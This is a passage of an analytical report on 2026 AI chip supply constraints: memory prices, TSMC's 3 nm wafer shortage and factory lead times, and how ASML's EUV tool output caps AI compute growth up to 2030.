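Han (2026) relays a more alarming forecast in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, that supply from the leading makers will fall by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. Their total output is very unlikely to fall that much while their factories keep running. The forecast probably describes the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, such as companies that assemble memory modules for PCs. Han (2026) had already reported in September, in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price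 rally extends into 2027*, that such contracts were making the shortage worse.

### Prices in late 2026

DRAM sales exceeded $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.5% from the previous quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that sales rose 369% in a year while shipments rose only about 4%. That means the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold.

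Shipments measured in bits somewhat understate growth in factory output, because a wafer of HBM contains fewer bits than a wafer of other DRAM. If HBM's share of DRAM wafers rose from 10% to 15%, total bits would fall by about 4% with the same number of wafers. Even so, buyers paid almost five times as much for hardly any more memory, which is strong evidence that production was at its limit.

DRAM contract prices are now rising more slowly. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives increases of about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. TrendForce forecasts a rise of 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM in the fourth quarter. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, which together imply a further rise of 8% to 31% over the year. None of these forecasts shows prices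 falling, so the slower increases don't mean that the shortage is ending.

Memory was already the largest part of an accelerator's component cost before most of these increases. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The late 2025 figure could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if all the cost estimates are off in the least favourable directions. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15% over the same period, and logic dies stayed at 13% or 14%. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

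HBM's share will probably be higher in 2027. TrendForce expects HBM4, the generation in Rubin, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At those prices, the 288 GB in a B300 would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. The low end is twice the cost of all the components in an H200.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) goes further, estimating that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows 50%. If so, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. That is hard to believe, because Nvidia forecasts revenue growth of 70% for roughly the same period and the cloud companies are still building data centres. Either the 68% is too high or total spending will grow faster than TrendForce expects. In March, Patel put memory's share of 2026 spending at only about 30%.

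### Why ordinary DRAM is a poor substitute

If HBM needs three or four times the wafer area, accelerators with ordinary DRAM would seem to be an easy way to get more memory from the same factories. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested this in the March interview, arguing that AI agents that work alone for hours don't need instant answers and so might run on slower memory.

The main obstacle to getting data from memory into a logic die is the limited length of the die's edge, which engineers call the shoreline. Data enter and leave along this edge. The largest possible die measures 26 by 33 mm, and connections to other chips take up part of its edge. Memory for an accelerator therefore has to deliver as much data as possible through each millimetre.

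A stack of HBM4 occupies 11 to 13 mm of chip edge and has 2,048 data lines. Each line transfers about 10 billion bits per second, so at eight bits per byte the stack transfers about 2.5 terabytes per second. The same length of edge fits 64 or perhaps 128 DDR5 lines at up to 8 billion bits per second each, which gives 64 to 128 gigabytes per second.

| Memory | Data per second through 13 mm of edge | Per millimetre |
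|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | about 2,560 GB | about 200 GB |
| DDR5 | 64–128 GB | 5–10 GB |

DDR5 provides three to four times as many bits per wafer as HBM but only a twentieth to a fortieth of the bandwidth per millimetre. Memory bandwidth already limits how fast an accelerator generates text, so using DDR5 to save DRAM wafers would waste logic wafers by leaving most of the accelerator's arithmetic circuits idle during that work.

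Dylan Patel also doubts that customers want slower models. He estimates that Anthropic could have cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of four or five by running it at half the speed on its existing HBM hardware, but it chose not to. That choice shows what customers would pay for in early 2026, when memory was much cheaper. At today's prices, a slow service might find more buyers, but DDR5 would run the model at much less than half the speed.

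Substitution works better for tasks limited by arithmetic, such as prefill, when the accelerator reads the user's input. Some AI chips use GDDR7, a type of DRAM from graphics cards that is faster than DDR5 and needs no CoWoS interposer. According to TrendForce's October analysis, AI chips are the main source of demand for GDDR7. But it is also scarce, because memory makers are using their most advanced DRAM lines for server memory instead.

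## Logic wafers: why new factories come late

Advanced logic wafers were already in short supply by late 2025, although AI designers used only about a tenth of them that year. The shortage got worse in 2026 because the designers all needed the same process at once. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) attributes the shortage to TSMC's 3 nm process, called N3.

In its first years, N3 was used mainly for phones and PCs. Apple used it for iPhones and Macs, and Intel for laptop processors. AI chips now use it too. Google started N3 production with its TPU v7 in 2025 and is keeping the next TPU on N3. Nvidia began moving to N3 with Rubin in 2026, and Amazon's first Trainium3 wafers entered production early that year. AMD already used N3 for the MI350 and needs it for parts of the MI400, although the MI400's main computing dies use 2 nm.

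Other data-centre chips also moved to N3. They include Nvidia's Vera (the central processor that accompanies Rubin), the switch chips inside a Rubin rack, newer network switches from Nvidia and Broadcom, and the signal processors in fast optical links. Each extra Rubin rack therefore needs N3 wafers for several kinds of chip.

### AI's share of N3

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They combine SemiAnalysis's own models of accelerator production and factory capacity, so outsiders can't check most of the inputs. Their figures include central processors and network chips for AI servers. Epoch AI's estimate of 10% for 2025 counts only accelerators, as a share of all wafers at 5 nm and below, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be read as a single trend.

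If the estimate is right, AI designers will soon run out of N3 wafers to take from other customers. If N3 output grows 25% in 2027, AI's wafer supply would increase about 1.8-fold and everyone else's would fall by 56%. After that, taking all of the remaining 14% of N3 output would give AI only 16% more wafers.

Some phone makers had already planned to move to 2 nm, and the N3 shortage is probably speeding up that move. Others may keep older products on sale for longer. Chiam and colleagues expect that phone makers who stay on N3 won't get all the wafers they want.

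TSMC's results show a milder squeeze so far. Its revenue from smartphone chips fell from about $10.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though part of that drop may be seasonal. Over the same period, revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and PC processors, rose from $18.5 billion to almost $32 billion. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April that the company does not "play favorites among our customers", but Chiam and colleagues say that AI customers get clear priority.

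Phone makers could still give up more wafers in an emergency. SemiAnalysis expected them to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026 and calculated that a quarter of these would be enough for 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. That is only six or seven Rubins per wafer, while a wafer of dies this large should supply about 22 two-die packages at 70% yield. The other N3 chips in a Rubin rack may explain some of the difference, and low early yields may explain the rest. Either way, a forecaster who counts only the accelerator's dies will overestimate how much computing power an N3 wafer adds.

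### From decision to full output

TSMC's planning starts with its customers' future products. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (January 2026), Wei said that the company now works with customers at least two to three years ahead. It compares their plans with its own view of the market before committing money to a factory.

It then needs a site with permits, water and a large supply of electricity. In January TSMC had just bought a second plot in Arizona and was applying for permits for its fourth factory there. Wei said he worried about having enough electricity to expand in Taiwan.

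Builders then put up the factory and its clean room. According to SemiAnalysis, this step is TSMC's current bottleneck, because the company has no room for more N3 machines until it finishes more clean rooms.

TSMC orders machines during construction because many take a long time to arrive. Technicians can install them only once the clean room is ready, and then connect each one to power, gases, chemicals and ultrapure water. Engineers then qualify the process by adjusting hundreds of steps until test wafers meet the specification. An advanced wafer spends around three months on the line, so a mistake in an early step may take months to show up in a finished chip.

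Once the factory starts selling wafers, TSMC adds machines and raises the yield until the plant reaches full output.

| Stage | Duration |
|---|---|
| Site, building, clean room, machines and qualification | 2–3 years |
| Of this, from finished building to first volume production (second Arizona factory) | about 18–20 months |
| From first volume production to full output | 1–2 years |

Wei gave both the two- to three-year figure and the time to reach full output in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The Arizona figure follows from the company's schedule. TSMC had finished the building by mid-January 2026 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, so more than half of the wait can come after the building is complete.

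Construction and the climb to full output together take three to five years. A factory that TSMC started in January 2026 would sell its first wafers in 2028 or 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Wei told analysts that the company's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to supply that year and only "a little bit" in 2027.

Data centres can go up much faster than chip factories. Dylan Patel says construction takes less than a year and that Amazon has built some in eight months. A data centre started in January 2027 could be ready for accelerators by September. The wafers for those accelerators would have to come from factories that TSMC began building in 2024 or early 2025 at the latest.

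TSMC therefore has to predict demand about three years ahead, and small errors in the growth rate compound. If annual additions of AI compute grow 2.5× a year and computing power per wafer grows 1.4×, AI chip designers will need 5.7 times as many wafers in three years. If additions only double each year, they will need 2.9 times as many. A company that builds for the higher figure when demand matches the lower one will have about twice the AI capacity it can sell.

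### Why TSMC built less than buyers now want

TSMC's capital spending hardly changed in the years when it would have had to start building factories to have them ready for 2026. The table combines figures from its earnings calls with analysts' forecasts for 2027. 张's *台积电法说会* reports those forecasts alongside a Chinese transcript of the October 2026 call.

| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 together | about $66 billion |
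| 2023 | about $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion |
| 2027 (analysts' forecasts) | $75–90 billion |

The low spending of 2023 and 2024 followed a boom. In 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, TSMC announced a plan to invest $100 billion in three years, and it spent about $96 billion. Demand for most products other than AI chips then weakened, and TSMC says this demand reached its low point only in 2025. Chipmakers have been through many such cycles, and Dylan Patel says this is one reason the whole supply chain has been slow to expand.

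An empty factory costs nearly as much as a full one, because the owner has already bought the machines. Suppose a wafer sells for $20,000, materials cost $2,000, and the factory's fixed costs are $5,000 per wafer when it is full. If orders fall by half, the fixed costs double to $10,000 per wafer, and the gross profit per wafer falls from $13,000 to $8,000. Because the factory also sells half as many wafers, its total gross profit drops by 69%.

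TSMC is also wary of its customers' forecasts. "All the truth together is not a truth," Wei said in July in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He believed each customer was honest, but their plans added up to more than he thought the market could absorb. This can easily happen when customers compete. If Nvidia plans for 75% of the accelerator market, Google for 25%, and AMD and Amazon for 10% each, their combined orders come to 120% of the market.

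Every company further up the chain may discount its customer's forecast in the same way. Suppose a cloud company, a chip designer, TSMC and a toolmaker each plan for 80% of the growth their own customer predicts. The toolmaker then prepares for only 41% of the growth that the AI developer at the end of the chain expected. These percentages are invented, but Dylan Patel describes the same habit. He says suppliers regularly tell his firm that its forecasts are too high, and when one turns out to be right, they say the same about the next year's.

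TSMC also prefers customers whose orders are steady. According to Dylan Patel, it would rather use N3 wafers for Amazon's Graviton, an ordinary server processor, than for Amazon's Trainium accelerators, because it expects demand for server processors to grow more slowly but more reliably. Nvidia overcame this reluctance by signing orders early that it couldn't cancel, and it may also have paid deposits. Google and Amazon were slower to ask.

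Google's experience suggests that TSMC wasn't the only company to underestimate demand. In the third quarter of 2025 Google raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks, largely to supply Anthropic, and had to explain the sudden increase to TSMC. When Google later asked for still more, TSMC reportedly offered only 5% to 10% extra for 2026. (Dylan Patel pieced this account together from supply-chain data and calls it his own narrative.)

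### Was TSMC too cautious?

Wei defends the caution by pointing to the size of the investment. In January he said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless spending on this scale would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months asking customers, and the cloud companies that buy from them, about their finances and what they used AI for. TSMC also checks the progress of data centres, down to the racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

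TSMC wants its revenue to grow faster than its capital spending, and it has promised investors a long-term gross margin of at least 56%. New factories make both goals harder to meet. The company says that capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm and will cost even more at the next node.

Chiam and colleagues think TSMC was "caught flat-footed". The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. In April, Sunny Lin of UBS asked whether tight supply would push customers towards rivals. Wei answered that TSMC builds to meet its customers' demand, whatever its competitors do. In July, Gokul Hariharan, a JPMorgan analyst, suggested to Wei that a long shortage isn't good for a market leader either.

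A stronger criticism is that TSMC bears most of the loss if it builds too much, but its customers and the AI developers they supply lose much more than TSMC does if it builds too little. In March the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that Nvidia was earning about $160 billion a year from chips that used only a small part of the $100 billion TSMC had invested over three years. A level of investment that is prudent for TSMC can therefore be far too low for the industry.

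Higher wafer prices would give TSMC more reason to take the risk of building more factories, but Wei has ruled out sudden large increases. In July he joked that he envied a memory maker's 86% gross margin (TSMC's was 68%) and said that customers could not survive fourfold or fivefold price rises. Customers could instead guarantee their orders years ahead or help pay for factories. Such commitments may become more common as TSMC's position strengthens. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply chain see the company using its bargaining power more openly.

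TSMC's restraint in 2023 is easy to defend, since its other markets were weak and the AI boom was only a few months old. The case for restraint in 2024 is less clear, because Nvidia's accelerator sales more than doubled that year while TSMC's spending fell slightly. But packaging and memory were limiting production, and AI used only about 7% of advanced wafers, so more logic factories would not have looked urgent.

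TSMC's failure to foresee so many AI chips arriving at N3 at the same time is harder to excuse. It says it has a very good idea of its customers' product plans for several years ahead, so it must have known which node they would use. It seems to have misjudged the quantities, and it was still doing so this year. In January it expected 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30%, and by October it expected about 44%.

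TSMC could still build too many factories, because those it starts now will open in 2028 or later, when demand may be lower. Asian chip shares fell sharply on the day of its October call as investors worried about how AI companies would pay for their data centres. TSMC replied that demand still exceeded supply after it had allowed for electricity and its customers' finances, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

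### Getting more from existing factories

For 2026 and 2027, TSMC depends mostly on the factories it already has. It is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm and using its 7 nm and 5 nm lines to support N3 production. It is also running its machines harder. SemiAnalysis expected use of N3 lines to exceed 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because the rating allows for some downtime. Converting 5 nm machines reduces capacity for the 5 nm-family wafers that Blackwell AI accelerators still need.

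These measures helped TSMC increase its revenue from N3 by roughly 60% in nine months, before any of the additional N3 factories had opened. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 28% in the last quarter of 2025 to 33% in the third quarter of 2026, while the company's total revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. Higher prices may explain part of this growth, so the number of wafers probably grew less. Still, a forecast that allows no growth in N3 supply until new factories open would be too pessimistic.

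### When the new plants add output

TSMC normally stops expanding a node's capacity once it reaches a planned level. In April 2026 it broke with this practice and announced three more N3 factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October it added a fourth, in Tainan.

| Factory | Process | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan, first additional factory | 3 nm | First half of 2027 |
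| Arizona, second factory | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second additional factory | 3 nm | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 3 nm | 2028 |

TSMC announced its first Tainan factory about a year before production is due to start and the second 15 to 20 months before, although such factories take two to three years to build. It had probably prepared the sites or begun construction before the announcements. In Japan, it started building before it settled on 3 nm. Announcement dates are therefore a poor basis for estimating when a factory will open.

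The dates also mark only the start of production. If each factory takes one to two years to reach full output, the first Tainan plant will do so between early 2028 and mid-2029, and the Japanese plant between 2029 and 2030. Accelerators ship about four months after TSMC makes their logic dies, so even the earliest of the four factories will add little to the AI compute sold in 2027.

New supply at 2 nm comes sooner. TSMC began volume production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in late 2025 and expects its yearly capacity for the 2 nm family to more than double in 2027. Phones will use much of this capacity at first, which will free N3 wafers for AI chips. The next node, A14, is due to enter volume production in 2028.

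The schedule beyond these plants is vague. TSMC is building a third factory in Arizona, and in July it raised its planned investment there by $100 billion to $265 billion. Wei said the new money would pay for perhaps four or more factories, including packaging plants, but gave no dates because the pace depends on the market. TSMC is also considering Texas, where it may work with Elon Musk's Terafab project, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). TSMC plans 13 advanced logic and packaging factories in Taiwan over the next several years. These totals don't show how many logic wafers TSMC will add in a particular year.

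Spending is an imperfect guide too. The 2026 budget is about 50% higher than 2025 spending, but Wei said that inflation had raised the price of machines, and 2 nm capacity costs more than older capacity. TSMC also spent only $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it needs to spend another $19.4 billion in the last quarter to reach the bottom of its range, and its largest quarter so far this year was $15.7 billion.

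Even if TSMC meets its growth forecast, AI compute may grow more slowly than it has recently. In January the company forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a percentage in the mid-to-high fifties each year from 2024 to 2029. If wafer prices stayed the same and computing power per wafer grew 1.4× a year, the computing power added each year would grow about 2.2× annually, compared with 2.5× recently. Higher wafer prices would reduce that growth further. In July, Wei said the outlook had strengthened but gave no new figure.

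### How long the shortfall may last

Wei and his colleagues have described the shortage in increasingly serious terms. VectorShift's summary of the October 2025 call reports that capacity was very tight for both wafers and packaging. In January 2026 Wei said that cloud companies had told him TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck, ahead of electricity. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 or 2029. In July a Deutsche Bank analyst asked whether demand at 3 nm and below exceeded supply by more than 30% to 50%. Wei gave no figure but called the gap "very big". By October TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

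TSMC is backing its statements about strong demand with its own money, although it benefits when investors and customers believe them, and buyers in a shortage may ask for more than they need. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that, according to senior vice president Jeffrey Hou, TSMC had by July raised its forecast of equipment purchases to 1.9 times its end-2025 estimate. Its 2026 budget rose by only about 15% over the same period, so many of those machines will probably arrive, and appear in its spending, after 2026.

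Toolmakers may struggle to deliver the equipment. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but three months later it acknowledged that equipment supply was tight.

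## Lithography machines and the ceiling on output around 2030

Chipmakers are waiting for many kinds of equipment, and EUV tools, which only ASML makes, are among the hardest to produce quickly. In October 2026 the company said its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

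Outside China, every wafer at 5 nm and below passes through extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools many times, so the number of these tools limits how many AI chips factories can make. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that by 2030 the world's EUV tools could make enough chips for about 200 gigawatts of new AI data centres a year if they were used only for AI chips. He expected the US to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026.

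### What an EUV tool does

Before a wafer enters the tool, the factory coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. The tool reflects EUV light off a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, onto an area of the wafer measuring at most 26 by 33 mm. It repeats this area by area until it has exposed the whole wafer, which completes one EUV pass. Other machines etch the wafer, deposit material and clean it, often in dozens of steps, before it returns for the next EUV layer.

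A 3 nm wafer needs about 70 layers of lithography, and about 20 of them require EUV. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the rest. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, or the wires miss their connections. The tool also has to work fast. The largest area a tool can expose at once fits about 80 times on a wafer, so a tool that processes 75 wafers an hour has roughly 0.6 seconds for each exposure, including the time it takes to move.

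### Why ASML can't quickly make more

An EUV tool has four main parts: a light source, optics, a stage that moves the mask and a stage that moves the wafer. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source. The source releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third makes the tin emit light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

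Carl Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors that direct this light. Each mirror has a stack of very thin layers, and a small defect in the layers or an error in the mirror's curvature can ruin the image. Dylan Patel describes the manufacturing as "quite artisanal" and thinks each tool contains about 18 mirrors. If so, the 65 tools ASML expects to ship in 2026 need fewer than 1,200 mirrors, too few for ordinary mass production.

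The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions during an exposure, and Dylan Patel puts their acceleration at about nine times that of gravity. The stages that carry them have to be accurate to less than a nanometre because small errors in each part add up.

Few people know how to build these parts. Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand Zeiss employees work on the optics, and that they are all so specialised that the company can't train replacements quickly. More than ten thousand direct and indirect suppliers contribute to an EUV tool, and a shortage at one of them can hold up the rest.

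ASML assembles and tests each lithography tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart and flies it to the customer on several planes. Technicians then spend many months putting it back together and testing it again before the customer can use it.

Suppliers' caution has also kept output down. In March, Dylan Patel said that ASML and Zeiss had not tried to expand on the scale that AI companies wanted, because they didn't expect demand to grow that much. ASML has since raised its plans considerably, so this is now less of an obstacle.

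### From tools to gigawatts

Dylan Patel started by estimating that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin accelerators requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EUV passes for the 3 nm wafers | 55,000 × 20 | 1.1 million |
| EUV passes for the 5 nm and DRAM wafers | total minus 3 nm passes | about 0.9 million |
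| EUV passes for one gigawatt | 1.1 million + 0.9 million | about 2 million |
| Passes per tool in a year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime | about 590,000 |
| Tools needed for one gigawatt a year | 2 million ÷ 590,000 | 3.4, or roughly 3.5 |
| Gigawatts a year from 700 tools | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 |

He didn't say how many EUV passes a DRAM wafer needs. If a 5 nm wafer needs about 14, the total implies nearly five per DRAM wafer, and memory accounts for about 40% of all EUV work. A forecast that counts only logic dies would therefore put the ceiling about 1.7 times as high.

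EUV tools cost very little compared with the data centres they supply. Each tool costs $300 million to $400 million, so the 3.5 tools needed to supply one gigawatt of data-centre capacity a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion. If the tools work for ten years, they can supply ten gigawatts, at an EUV cost of about $120 million per gigawatt. AI companies could afford to pay several times the current price for the tools, but paying more would do little to shorten the time it takes to train a mirror specialist.

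### How many tools there will be

Dylan Patel assumed that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV tools and that ASML would ship about 430 more from 2026 to 2030. He thought that even a very aggressive expansion would raise ASML's output to only a little over 100 tools a year by the end of the decade. Within four months, ASML's plans exceeded that forecast. In its July results, ASML (2026) said it would increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028.

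| Year | Dylan Patel's forecast (March 2026) | ASML's plans (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | between 80 and 100 | about 110, under study |
| 2030 | a little over 100 | no figure |

ASML's figures exclude high-NA, its newest type of EUV tool, which prints finer patterns and still sells in very small numbers. EUV shipments are only part of the company's total sales. Evertiq reports that ASML sold 113 new lithography systems in the third quarter of 2026, but most of them were DUV machines.

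In *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a Benzinga transcript, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that ASML could reach 110 tools a year without new clean rooms. When an analyst asked whether 85 was the most ASML could make in 2027, finance chief Roger Dassen answered that the number reflected the current balance between demand and supply, and that ASML would look for ways to make more if customers needed considerably more.

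By October, Fouquet was saying that ASML was looking for ways to raise its 2028 capacity by more than 30%. The company began building a second large industrial campus in Eindhoven on September 8, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML plans to update its long-term forecasts in June 2027.

These plans could still shrink. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that customers interested in future orders may not buy, and that forecasts can change before ASML delivers the machines. Orders for 2027 are firmer, since ASML said in July that they already covered nearly all of that year's planned EUV output.

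Higher shipments take time to raise chip production. If a tool takes six months to reassemble and test, one that ASML ships in June 2030 won't start production until December. On average, the tools at work during 2030 will therefore be roughly those shipped by the end of 2029. ASML's plans would raise the total from 275 tools to 535 by the end of 2028, and shipping another 110 in 2029 would bring it to 645. That is fewer than the 700 in the March calculation, even though ASML now plans to build tools faster, because Dylan Patel had included the tools that ASML would ship in 2030.

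The large number of older tools also makes the total slow to change. If ASML shipped 125 tools in 2028 and 160 in 2029, 710 would be at work in 2030, only 10% more than in the slower plan. An even bigger expansion that began in 2030 would add almost nothing until 2031.

### Faster tools and extra layers

Dylan Patel said he was ignoring improvements in the tools to keep his calculation simple, but that omission makes a considerable difference. On the July call, Dassen said shipping 30% more tools in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments. The average tool shipped in 2027 would therefore process about 12% more wafers than the average tool shipped in 2026.

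The gain comes from a change of models. ASML is still shipping some of its older D model in 2026 but expects to use up its last Zeiss optics for that model this year. In 2027 it will ship mainly the faster E and F models, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Taiwanese transcript of the same call.

If new tools keep improving by 12% a year and existing ones are not upgraded, the average speed of the 645 tools in use in 2030 will be about 84 wafers an hour, up from 75. Upgrades to existing tools would raise it further. Nordqvist notes that ASML earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines in the third quarter of 2026. ASML doesn't say how much extra output the upgrades provide, and a factory benefits only if its other machines can keep up.

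ASML and its suppliers are also working to increase the power of the light source from 500 watts to 1,000. This would less than double a tool's speed, because the light is on for only part of the time spent on each wafer. At 75 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 48 seconds. If the light is on for 36 of those seconds, doubling its power would save 18 seconds, and the tool could process 120 wafers an hour.

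Chips will probably also need more EUV passes. Memory makers are replacing some groups of DUV exposures with a single EUV exposure because it costs less. Two more EUV passes on each of the 170,000 DRAM wafers would add 340,000 passes to the 2 million needed for a gigawatt. That 17% increase would more than cancel the gain from 75 to 84 wafers an hour.

Output of logic chips depends heavily on how manufacturers print features too fine for a single pass through a standard EUV tool. They can split the pattern over two or three passes, which uses more of the tools' time, or buy a high-NA tool that can print it in one. Intel uses high-NA tools for some of its Core Ultra Series 3 processors. TSMC considers them too expensive, according to an analyst in the Benzinga transcript. If TSMC doesn't change its view, its most advanced wafers may need more passes through standard tools.

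### What phones and other products leave for AI

The 200-gigawatt ceiling assumes that EUV tools make only AI chips and the memory and other parts for AI data centres. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expected the US to add this year would occupy about 70 tools, a quarter of the 275 or so in existence. This estimate is rough because most of this year's accelerators are Blackwells rather than Rubins, and other countries are adding data centres too. The remaining 200 or so tools would be used to make chips for phones, PCs and other products, or to develop new processes.

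If those uses still need about 200 tools in 2030, roughly 70% of the 645 would be available for AI. The table shows how the ceiling changes with the AI share and the tools' average speed, assuming 2 million passes per gigawatt.

| Average speed | All tools work for AI | 70% for AI | 50% for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 wafers an hour | 191 GW a year | 133 GW | 95 GW |
| 84 wafers an hour | 214 GW a year | 150 GW | 107 GW |
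| 100 wafers an hour | 254 GW a year | 178 GW | 127 GW |

If AI gets all the tools, the ceiling is still close to 200 gigawatts a year, because two errors in the March calculation roughly offset each other. It counted too many tools in use, but it also assumed that they would not get any faster. The share of tools that goes to AI makes a bigger difference, and a more realistic ceiling is about 150 gigawatts a year. Two extra lithography passes per DRAM wafer would lower that to about 130.

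OpenAI's Sam Altman wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. Dylan Patel called this compatible with the supply of tools, since it would take about a quarter of the output if the tools can support 200 gigawatts a year. If they can support only 150, it would take about a third. Elon Musk wants to put 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029. Together, the two targets would use up all 150 gigawatts and leave nothing for Google or Anthropic, which Patel expects to want about as much as OpenAI.

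### How fast AI compute could grow

Going from 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 to 200 in 2030 would be a tenfold increase, or growth of about 1.8× a year. With a ceiling of 150 gigawatts, growth would be about 1.65× a year. Worldwide growth would be slower than either figure, because the 20-gigawatt starting point covers only the US.

A ceiling in gigawatts measures electricity, but EUV tools limit the number of wafers. If a new accelerator did the same work as Rubin with the same amount of silicon and half the power, the tools could supply only half as many gigawatts of chips, but those chips would provide the same computing power. Converting the ceiling into H100-equivalents makes the comparison with past growth safer.

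SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC could make six or seven Rubins from each extra 3 nm wafer, so 55,000 wafers would yield about 350,000. Dividing a gigawatt of data-centre power among them gives each Rubin about 2.8 kilowatts, including its share of the processors, network switches and cooling. Each one performs about 8.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so a gigawatt of Rubins provides about 3 million H100-equivalents.

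With Rubin-level chips, 150 gigawatts a year would add about 450 million H100-equivalents. Additions in 2026 will be about 33 million if they grow 2.5× from the year before. Annual additions would then have to grow about 1.9× a year to reach 450 million by 2030.

Better chips would raise that limit. If the chips of 2030 provide twice as much computing power per EUV pass as Rubin, annual additions can grow about 2.3× a year. Sustaining 2.5× a year would require 2.9 times as much computing power per pass as Rubin, and 3× a year would require about six times as much.

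If computing power per wafer grows 1.4× a year for three years after Rubin reaches high volume in 2027, it will be about 2.7 times Rubin's level in 2030. Growth in AI compute of 2.5× a year until then is therefore barely possible, provided that chips don't need many more EUV passes per wafer. Tripling every year looks out of reach even if AI gets 70% of the EUV machines' output.

Once AI's share of that output stops rising, growth will slow further. Another 110 tools in 2030 would increase the total by only 17%. Because the new tools are faster, the number of EUV passes could grow by about 23%. If the number of passes per wafer stays the same, combining this with 1.4× growth in computing power per wafer means the total computing power produced would grow about 1.7× a year.

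EUV tools may not limit production every year before 2030. Dylan Patel expects them to become the main constraint in 2028 or 2029, after factory construction and the DRAM shortage. ASML's October statement shows that customers want more EUV tools than the company plans to deliver, which suggests that the tools could run short sooner. But chipmakers may be ordering tools for clean rooms that aren't finished, in which case a late tool wouldn't reduce output.

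### The rest of the equipment

A 3 nm wafer also needs about 50 layers of DUV lithography, as well as etching, deposition and cleaning. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion DUV systems, its most advanced DUV machines, in 2026, about as many as in 2025. It plans to increase capacity by 30% in 2027. More EUV tools would not raise a factory's output if it had too few machines for any of these other steps.

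Pushkar Ranade, Intel's chief technology officer, estimates that Intel could only double its output of leading-edge wafers with today's global stock of chipmaking tools, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *What will computer chips look like in 2045?*. A short summary from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *英特尔CTO：芯片设备远远跟不上芯片需求*, adds that a tenfold increase isn't possible. According to the summary, Ranade thinks AI compute can hardly keep tripling every year unless equipment makers and their suppliers at every level expand together.

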